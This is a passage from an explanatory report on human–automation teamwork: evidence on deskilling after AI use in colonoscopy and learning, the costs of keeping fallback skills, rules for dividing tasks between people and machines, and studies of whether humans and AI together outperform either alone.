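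Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The clinics were part of a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

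| Period | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, on days with it off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, on days with it on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's sex, whether the patient was 60 or older, and differences between doctors. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

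But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods. At the clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, detection fell by 12 percentage points, and some of that drop may be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

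The results from days when doctors used AI are consistent with either heavier workloads or a loss of skill. Doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had before its introduction, although after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. Heavier workloads would lower detection on all days, and a loss of skill could produce the same pattern if the AI made up for only part of it.

Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, asked whether the doctors had changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors give less attention to spotting growths and more to exposing the whole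 bowel wall or deciding what to do next. Habits are easier to change back than lost skills are to relearn, but a patient examined without AI is no better off if the cause is habit. In their reply to the letters, the researchers said the study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. They found too few to rule out a moderate change, but the growths they no longer found seem to have been mostly less serious ones.

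### Later colonoscopy studies

The first direct test of what happens when doctors stop using the AI found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

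| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian study, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. The Norwegian result is hard to reconcile with a lasting fall of that size, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

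Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much, which could also explain the difference. The measure also leaves out the smallest growths. For the inexperienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

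A three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), also found no decline. It compared 4,712 matched examinations at a centre where half the rooms had AI. In examinations without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. But a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It attributes this to AI drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. If so, a stable detection rate could hide a change for the worse. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients could also explain the result.

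The colonoscopy evidence therefore supports the claim that doctors who use AI on some days may do worse on days without it, but does not establish a lasting loss of skill.

### Beginners who learn with AI

Experiments with learners give clearer results because they can use a control group that never has the AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of a term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, one with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and one with a version that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers.

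Students with the ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems. When they later worked without it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. According to the study, they had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The version that gave hints largely prevented this harm. It worked more like an extending tool, because the students still had to take each step themselves.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning to use an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse afterward at reading and debugging code without help. Programmers need these skills to check an AI agent's work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) adds that the effect on learning depended on how people interacted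 with the AI. In the web game experiment described earlier, students who had used an agent also understood less of their own code.

The inexperienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with AI, and their detection rate fell part of the way back when they stopped using it. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were about the same after the doctors stopped using AI as before they started (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), so there is no clear sign that they learned anything lasting from it.

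Evidence for mis-skilling is more limited. In the exchange of letters about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes over less of the bowel wall and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. They worry that trainees will learn to wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. The experiment shows how people behave while the AI is on, but it did not test whether trainees carry the habit into unaided work.

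Employers can have learners attempt a task before they use AI. Singh and colleagues list several methods institutions use, such as requiring a minimum number of cases without AI before granting access, or having people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. The oil company Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem before they use AI. Leaving the choice to learners is less promising, because in one study Singh and colleagues cite, people asked for too much help even when they understood its long-term downside.

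### Why the loss is hard to see

While the machine is working, people and the machine together may do as well as ever or better, so their joint results don't show how well the people would do alone. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until somebody takes the AI away. The fall in Poland was noticed only because the clinics had days with the AI switched off.

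People can't reliably judge how much skill they have lost. Haslbeck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pilots performed below certification standards when flying a simulator by hand, and overrated their own skill.

Regulators have also had trouble detecting the problem. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

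### Why a firm may let its fallback weaken

Practice costs money, because a person working unaided is usually slower than the machine and may do worse work. A firm therefore has to decide how much to spend on maintaining skills it currently hardly needs.

Gan and Gan model this choice for an organisation that catches errors with both human reviewers and an automated checker. They measure how well reviewers or the checker can tell errors from good work by an index from signal detection theory,

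*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good work wrongly flagged),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If the human and the machine supply independent evidence, their contributions to *d′*² simply add up.

The table compares two organisations in the model. Both wrongly flag 5% of good work, and each chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost, including all the harm from missed errors.

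| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution to *d′*² | 2.25 | 16 |
| Contribution of the human skill the organisation keeps | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods after it fails | 77.8% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the stronger checker keeps less skill because extra skill helps it little from day to day. Adding one unit to its level of 0.48 would raise the share of errors caught only from 99.3% to 99.5%. With the weaker checker, the same addition would raise the share from 53% to 64%. When the stronger checker fails, the organisation starts rebuilding its skill at once but misses most errors in the meantime.

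So far this choice is sensible, because the organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm. If customers or patients bear part of the harm, the organisation has more reason to spend less on skill. In a version with a checker of intermediate strength, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears all of it catches 50%.

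Singh and colleagues add that trained workers can leave. In their model, a firm decides how involved to keep workers who perform below the AI's level. If the workers can't change jobs, the firm keeps the least skilled most involved, because they have the most to learn and cost the least to bring up to a useful level. If workers can change jobs, a rival may benefit from their skill, so the firm invests less. But if those workers strongly prefer jobs that teach them something, the firm may compete for them by keeping them involved. It then concentrates on the more skilled ones, who gain most in the labour market.

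The model also treats the quality of the AI's work separately from how often the AI fails. A firm needs a fallback less often if the AI fails less often, but not if only the quality of its work improves. A firm that cuts practice because the AI's output has improved may therefore be responding to the wrong change.

Both papers are theoretical. Gan and Gan chose the numbers in the table to illustrate the argument. The models explain why a well-run firm might let its fallback weaken, but they can't show how many firms do.

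### When losing a skill is acceptable

People have good reason to give up some skills. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilots, which let people put their effort elsewhere. Most of the radar examination mentioned earlier tested skills that new equipment had made unnecessary, which shows that keeping old skills can crowd out training in new ones. An organisation may need few or no people in reserve if a second machine can take over, or if the work can safely wait until the first is repaired.

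A machine's benefits may also outweigh some loss of skill. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* reports a 2026 study of more than three million colonoscopies. Doctors found more adenomas in 2022–2025, when clinics were adopting AI, than in 2015–2019, and fewer patients developed cancer between examinations. Many other things may have changed between those periods, so the improvement can't all be credited to AI. Still, a clinic shouldn't give up a useful system just to keep its doctors in practice.

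A simple calculation shows when greater reliability makes practice unnecessary. Let *f* be the number of times a year that the machine fails and a person has to do the task. Let *B* be the harm that a practised person would prevent each time, compared with an unpractised one, and *C* the yearly cost of practice. On average, practice pays for itself if

*f* × *B* > *C*.

Suppose practice costs a firm $20,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of harm each time the machine fails. Practice is worthwhile if the machine fails more than once every five years. If the machine fails once every 20 years, practice prevents an average of only $5,000 of harm a year, and the firm could reasonably stop it.

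Estimating *f* is difficult. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, ten years without a failure are still compatible with one every three or four years. An average is also a poor guide to a failure that would kill someone or ruin the firm. To guard against such failures, an organisation can set a minimum level of skill and maintain it however unlikely they are. In Gan and Gan's model, a requirement to be able to catch at least half of all errors at any time adds nothing to total cost with the weaker checkers, because their owners already keep enough skill. With the strongest checker, it adds about 15%.

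### Which skills to keep

Start from the list of steps that the machine performs and ask what a person would have to do if each one went wrong. A skill is worth keeping if at least one of these is true:

- The work must continue when the machine stops, and no other person or machine can take over in time.
- The operator needs the skill to recognise that the machine is wrong.
- Beginners need it in order to learn another skill that the organisation is keeping.

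A nurse who uses an infusion pump should still be able to do the arithmetic that reveals a wrong rate. The nurse needs to know how to set up a drip by hand only if a spare pump might not arrive in time. A programmer who supervises an AI agent needs to be able to read and debug code but can probably forget the exact wording of commands, which is easy to look up.

*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston, who would like society to agree on some "non-negotiable" skills, such as checking a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. These skills would help in almost any job, but each workplace will have to add its own.

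### How often to practise

The table gives the most useful evidence on intervals, together with some US rules that Casner and colleagues and Gan and Gan describe.

| Work | Evidence or rule |
|---|---|
| Instrument flying, 1971 experiment | After four months without flying, hand control had held up but mental skills had declined |
| Preparing infusions, hospital study described earlier | People who had prepared more than ten in the past week were less likely to make an error than those who had prepared none |
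| Flying by sight without passengers | Pilots may go almost two years without flying |
| Flying on instruments | Pilots may go six months without flying |
| Airline flying | At least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days |
| Operating a nuclear reactor | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, and a test every year |

The rules require more frequent practice for work that depends more on thinking, which agrees with the experiments. But the rules reflect what regulators consider acceptable, and the six-month limit for instrument flying is longer than the four months after which mental skills had declined.

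None of these figures comes from people who check an AI's work. As a starting point, it seems reasonable to practise mental skills such as diagnosis and navigation at least once a quarter, and precise manual skills at least once a month. An organisation should then adjust these intervals to its own test results. For example, if people exceed the required standard by 30% after practice and lose 5% of their remaining skill each month, after *n* months they have 1.3 × 0.95ⁿ times the skill they need. This falls below 1 in the sixth month, so they should practise at least every five months. If they lose 10% a month, they should practise every two months.

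Operators need a larger margin of skill if the machine could be out of service for a long time. In an example from Gan and Gan, skill falls by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, so people must start about 37% above the requirement to keep meeting it until the training helps. A reactor operator who misses the quarterly minimum must do 40 hours of supervised work before returning to normal duty, and other employers could copy that rule.

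What operators practice matters as well as how often they practice. Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots, 11 of whom sometimes flew by hand, but with a display that showed them how to move the controls. The researchers doubt that this maintains the skill of reading the instruments. Practice should therefore include the mental tasks that the machine normally handles, with unfamiliar faults as well as the usual ones. Computer-based simulators may be enough for much of this practice.

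People also need permission to practise. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying on ordinary flights. Some pilots avoid it because they fear the aircraft's data recording will show them exceeding set limits. An employer that wants people to practise on real work should choose quiet periods, keep the machine ready to take over, and avoid punishing small errors made while the machine is off.

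## Deciding which parts of a task to hand over

An organisation that hands less to a machine has fewer skills to maintain by practice, but it gives up some of the machine's speed and accuracy. Engineers have proposed several rules for choosing where to divide a task, and each works well for some tasks and badly for others.

### Automate whatever you can

The oldest rule is to automate every part of a task that a machine can do and leave the rest to people. In *A Mature Role for Automation*, a blog post for engineers who run websites, Allspaw writes that Alphonse Chapanis, a founder of human factors, thought it reasonable to "mechanize everything that can be mechanized".

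Automating a task works best when designers can anticipate everything that might happen, as they nearly can with a rice cooker. Hollnagel and Woods, whom Allspaw quotes, would accept full automation only if the machine were guaranteed never to need sudden help, and they doubt that many such cases exist.

Elsewhere, people are left with whatever has not been automated, regardless of how well they do it. This includes the difficult tasks that Bainbridge described and jobs too trivial to be worth automating, such as sweeping the floor or loading a conveyor belt.

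The system administrator Tom Limoncelli describes the long-term result in *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron*, published in Communications of the ACM. A reader's team had automated a major process, and a few years later nobody remembered how to do it by hand or understood the automation well enough to debug it. Limoncelli explains that teams automate the easy cases first, so the remaining work gets harder, but the people doing it don't get any smarter. They also lose the easy cases that used to keep them in practice.

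But the remaining work does not always get harder. Limoncelli's team had a difficult rescue procedure that avoided restarting customers' virtual machines but risked losing their data. Once the team had fewer other tasks to think about, they realised that customers would much prefer a restart, and replaced the procedure with one they had already automated. It helps to ask whether a leftover task is necessary before training someone to do it.

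### Give each side what it does best

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Fitts and nine other psychologists compared the abilities of people and machines in a list, which Allspaw reproduces.

| People did better than the machines of 1951 at | Machines did better than people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
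| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

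Designers who follow the list give each part of a task to whichever side is better at it. Limoncelli applies this to a system that monitors servers. A computer collects measurements every five minutes, day and night, because people would get bored and careless doing this. It also raises alarms and draws graphs. People interpret the graphs and work out what has gone wrong.

The list goes out of date quickly. Its authors warned that they could not foresee what future machines would be able to do, and computers have since overtaken people at several items in the left-hand column, including storing facts. A company that divided its work by such a list five years ago would have to divide it again now.

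Real work is also hard to cut into pieces that match the list. Allspaw points out that engineers move constantly between calculating, judging, filtering and improvising, so passing the work back and forth at each change would take more effort than it saved. Even when the pieces are clear, designers rarely know how well people will do each one in a new system. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 assessment that function allocation would need large amounts of data on human performance, which did not exist and "probably never will".

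The rule can also leave people with a job that suits them poorly. When a machine takes over the parts of a task it does best, someone usually has to watch it. The foreword to the 1951 report mentions the view that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and that machines should perhaps do the monitoring instead.

Much of this criticism treats the list as a design procedure, which it was not meant to be. The list has held up rather well as a general description of what firms do, since they tend to automate a job once a machine can do it faster, more cheaply or more precisely than a person.

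### Divide the work so that each side can help the other

A later rule is to divide a task according to how people and machines will work together, including what people will keep learning. Limoncelli's team followed this rule, partly by accident, when it automated the repair of hundreds of physical servers that ran thousands of virtual machines.

The team first wrote five separate tools to move virtual machines off a faulty server, restart any that could not be moved, try simple fixes, send the server for repair and put it back into service. People used these tools by hand for some time, and could see what each one was doing and why. The team automated the whole process only after this, with a program that used the same tools in the same order as a person would. The program left a server alone if someone said they were working on it, and if it reached a situation it could not handle, it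 stopped and alerted a person.

The person on call had been getting one or two alerts a day, and afterwards typically got less than one a week. Team members kept improving the tools, so they kept learning how the system worked.

This is one team's account of its own project, with no comparison group. The rule is vague, and Limoncelli admits he has no formula for applying it. Keeping people involved also takes time, and they can't help when a process fails within seconds.

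### Filling in an interdependence table

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offer something closer to a formula in *Coactive Design*. They developed it for people working with robots, but it also suits other machines.

The designer lists the steps of a task and what each one requires, then rates everyone who might do each step. A *performer* may be able to do the step reliably, unreliably, only in part, or not at all. The designer also rates what a *supporter* could add. The performer may need help to finish the step, or help may only make the result more reliable or the work faster. Some steps allow no help. The designer then repeats the ratings with the roles reversed.

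Suppose a programmer and an AI agent have to change a billing program to give customers five extra days before a late fee. The table might look like this.

| Step | Agent as performer | Programmer's help | Programmer as performer | Agent's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find every place that calculates a late fee | Unreliable: may miss one | More reliable: remembers that a yearly report also adds fees | Unreliable: may miss one | Faster: searches every file |
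| Decide what happens if the fifth day is a public holiday | Partly able: the policy isn't written down | Required: asks the accounts department | Able | Faster: lists the cases the rule leaves open |
| Edit the code | Able | Little | Able | Faster |
| Check the new fees | Unreliable: may repeat its own misreading | More reliable: works out ten fees by hand | Unreliable: can check only a sample | More reliable: recalculates last year's bills and lists every fee that changed |

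The agent can edit the code alone, and the programmer has to settle the holiday rule. Both should take part in the other two steps, because neither is fully reliable there and they are likely to miss different things. A designer who considered only which was better at each step would have assigned each of these two steps to just one of them.

The designer can then work out what the two need from each other. Johnson and colleagues put these needs under three headings:

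- **Observability:** the programmer must be able to see the agent's list of places, not just the finished code.
- **Predictability:** the programmer must know that the agent will stop and ask about the holiday rule and not guess.
- **Directability:** the programmer must be able to add the yearly report to the list and have the agent continue from there.

Each way of providing help can create a new need. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog, who no longer needs to see the way but now has to tell the dog where to go. In the billing example, the programmer comes to depend on the agent's list, so somebody needs a way to tell whether it is complete. The designer should therefore go through the table again after each change.

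The table rates the ability to do each step but not the consequences of a mistake. Both the agent and the programmer can put the new code on the live system, but a mistake there would send wrong bills to customers. The table would be more useful with a column for the worst likely result of each step and whether anyone could reverse it.

### A robot, a hose and a script

Johnson and colleagues used their method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a tap and turn a valve.

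The operator could not help the robot balance because of the delay, so the team put a lot of work into making it walk reliably by itself. The robot could not recognise the hose, but the operator easily could. Either the operator or the robot could position the hand, but neither did it reliably, so the team supported both options.

At one stage the team automated picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt as a script and having the robot play it back. This often failed, because the robot could not detect whether it had a good grip and the operator no longer had a chance to check. The team then made the script run one step at a time and show each movement in advance, but when a step went wrong, the operator still had to stop and record a new script. In the final version the operator could change, repeat or skip any step.

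In the competition's five hose runs, the operator used 50 scripts, half of which ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused nine times per run to check the robot's work and made seven corrections. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time. The operator could also move the robot's joints one by one. This slow method made up only 1% of arm commands, but three of the five runs would have failed without it.

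The team came first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. Johnson and colleagues were on the team, and its good walking software must also have helped, so the result does not show how much the table contributed. The failed script is better evidence because the team saw what happened when it removed the operator's part and then put it back.

### How results change as the machine does more

The table helps to divide a particular task. Researchers have also asked whether a higher degree of automation has typical effects across many tasks.

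In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely the ranking correlated with the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that a higher degree always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
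|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, explain the nickname for this trade-off: the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

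The losses seemed largest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better. They advise that people keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions when failures would be serious.

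The boundary has become a popular design rule, but there is little evidence for it. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from a group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The researchers also looked for the boundary after seeing the data. The broader trade-off has more support, although the method counted only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. Nobody can use these correlations to predict how many more errors a particular machine will cause.

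Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the four experiments with other participants, such as air traffic controllers and airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and had no significant effect in two. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

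Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test of the trade-off in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews of licensed operators used a computer system that helped them follow written procedures. In one condition they carried out the steps themselves, and in three others the system did progressively more.

The crews first tested a set of pressure relief valves, and one stuck open. Later, a fault elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the same valve important again. Each time, the crew was supposed to close another valve to stop the loss of coolant.

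In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning found that the degree of automation had no significant effect on the crews' response time, performance or perceived workload. Situation awareness was higher with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. But the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties when the system did more, which fits the trade-off.

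In an earlier experiment in a French nuclear simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how people handled failures. Most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2019 study did not properly test the trade-off, mainly because the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A system that helps people manage faults may well be more useful when it does more, as long as it works. To test the trade-off, the researchers would have had to make the procedure system stop or give wrong advice.

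They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare gains with losses, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The study tested situation awareness by asking operators how important certain readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

The researchers responded to the point about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios, and still found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or performance (*p* = 0.70). The added data make a large effect less likely, at least for this kind of fault, but don't address the objection about which part failed.

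### What counts as an automation failure

Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly, without giving clear reasons. They use three aviation incidents to show what a narrow definition leaves out.

Under a narrow definition of failure, only a cable failed on the *Royal Majesty*, but the navigation system no longer showed the officers where they were. An experiment that simply switches off an autopilot would not reproduce their situation.

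Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), thinks human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, whether or not anything has failed. Chiou, in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), discusses the limits of the concept of automation failure as researchers include more in the system, and sees benefits in allowing several definitions. If the system includes the crew's training and the company's policies, almost any accident becomes an automation failure, and the term no longer helps predict anything.

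The two sides still disagree about how well results from students doing simplified tasks apply to experts in a control room, and about what would refute the trade-off. Its defenders treat it as a tendency, which can hold overall even if some studies don't find it. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that designers are told to expect it everywhere, so it ought to appear in a realistic simulator.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank real work by degree of automation. In a reanalysis of a 1998 experiment, they tried to classify six realistic scenarios by how long and how often the plant's automatic devices were active. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. Airlines had a similar difficulty. Some first set policies that defined fixed levels of automation, but pilots switch the parts of an autopilot on and off in many combinations that can't be ordered from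 least to most automated. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose a suitable combination.

More automation may help an operator deal with a fault elsewhere but make it harder to cope when the automation itself is wrong. A hospital buying a system that recommends treatments should therefore test both cases, for example with a patient whose condition suddenly changes and with a wrong recommendation.

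### When hiding the complexity prevents more harm

Automatic emergency braking, one of the best-measured successes of automation, chooses an action as well as analysing information. When a car is about to hit something, the system decides to brake and does so without asking the driver.

Jessica Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates*, compared police-reported crashes of cars that had these optional systems with those of the same models without them. Cars with only the warning system hit the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars that could also brake automatically hit it 50% less often. For crashes that caused injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%.

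The warning leaves the driver to choose and carry out the action, so comparing the two systems shows roughly how much handing over those stages added. Drivers who pay for optional safety equipment may be more careful than others, but that applies to both systems, so it does not easily explain the difference between them. Later cars seem to have done slightly better. A 2025 analysis by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a group of US carmakers and government researchers, found reductions of 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models.

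Emergency braking suits a machine unusually well. The right action is nearly always the same, a person often has no time to take over, and braking unnecessarily usually does less harm than a collision. The driver also continues to steer and watch the road, and so loses very little practice. Estimates of the benefit should still subtract crashes that the system causes, such as when a car brakes for no reason and the one behind runs into it.

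### Comparing errors over 10,000 cases

Few machines have such good accident records to go by, but an organisation can still make a rough comparison by measuring errors in a trial.

Suppose an information aid gathers and displays the evidence but leaves the decision to people, who make 150 errors in 10,000 cases. A machine that decides by itself makes 100 errors in the same cases. The operator who supervises it catches 30 of those, leaving 70.

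The machine clearly makes fewer errors, but its errors may do more harm, perhaps because nobody notices them for months. If each one does *k* times as much harm as an error made with the information aid, the machine does less harm overall as long as 70 × *k* is less than 150, or *k* is less than about 2.1.

Operators supervising a machine can also make things worse by changing decisions that were right. The machine is right in 9,900 cases, so an operator who changes 1% of those decisions adds 99 errors.

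| Arrangement | Errors left | Machine is better if each error costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides with an information aid | 150 | |
| Machine decides, nobody checks | 100 | 1.5 times as much |
| Machine decides, operator catches 30 errors | 70 | 2.1 times as much |
| Same, but operator also spoils 99 right decisions | 169 | 0.9 times as much |

In the last row, the supervised machine does worse than the machine on its own. An organisation that counts only the errors its operators catch would not notice this. In this example, supervision no longer reduces the number of errors once operators turn more than about 0.8% of the machine's right decisions into wrong ones.

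The machine will also be out of service at times. If operators who are out of practice then make errors in 10% of cases, using the machine still results in fewer errors overall unless it is unavailable for more than about 8.6% of cases. A short outage therefore does not cancel the benefit of using the machine, although it could if the errors made during the outage are more serious than the others, as they could be in an aircraft.

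The cost of an error is often the hardest number to estimate. A program with a misread rule gets every similar bill wrong, whereas a person who misjudges a late fee may get only one wrong, but a developer may be able to correct all the program's errors at once. The organisation should try several plausible values of *k*. If the same arrangement is best with all of them, it doesn't need a more precise estimate.

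### Do a person and an AI beat the better of the two?

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

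Combinations of people and AI tended to lose performance on decision tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image. They also tended to gain when the person was better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better. One likely reason is that the more skilled party can better judge when to accept the other's answer.

In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that the doctors' involvement improved on the AI's own answers.

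In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Three language models working alone from the same descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used any other source they liked. The people using the models often left out details that the models needed. The models tested are now old, but even a more accurate model can't take into account symptoms that users don't mention.

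Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, described earlier, produced a similar result with AI agents. Adding the testers' rejections to those of the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Besides accuracy, there are other reasons to keep a person involved: someone has to decide what the work is for, and someone has to be accountable for the result. But if the AI is usually more accurate on individual cases, giving a person the final decision on each one may lower accuracy, and the organisation should know by how much.

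### Dividing work with generative AI

Generative AI makes it easy to hand over more than intended, because the same program can look up a fact, analyse a case and recommend what to do. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that systems meant to support a person's decision often automate it by accident. The person becomes a passive supervisor and may reflect and learn less.

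A doctor might ask an AI system for help with a difficult case and receive a diagnosis with three reasons for it. The system has then already analysed the evidence and chosen an answer, though the hospital may call this decision support. The doctor could instead name two or three possible diagnoses and ask which findings count for and against each. The system would then do much of the analysis and leave the choice to the doctor.

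Where failures are a concern, slides hosted by the National Academies recommend having the machine help people assess a situation and leaving the decision to them. The slides also note that a lower degree of automation reduces its benefits as well as the harm when it fails. For example, if an AI is right more often than a doctor, some patients will get a worse diagnosis when the decision is left to the doctor.

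People can often judge how much of a task to hand over by how easily they can check the result. An agent can reasonably make the whole change if a programmer can check it in five minutes using tests the agent didn't write. If checking means working through the problem again, it is better to have the agent only search the files and list possible causes.

The division can also change within one job. As described earlier, users of Claude Code reject a far larger share of the agent's plans than of its commands, so it makes sense for them to focus on the plan. A separate automated check can then examine the commands, and the agent can stop for a person to review the few steps that nobody can undo. In the billing example, the programmer would settle the holiday rule and work out ten fees by hand before the agent started. The agent would then edit and test a copy of the program, and the programmer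 would compare its results with those ten fees before any customer received a bill.

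## Testing and repairing a division of work already in use

In the billing example, the programmer could decide who did what before the agent started. Most organisations already have a tool that people have used for months and have developed unplanned habits around. These organisations need to find out how well people check the tool now, repair whatever is failing, and measure again.

### Planting known errors

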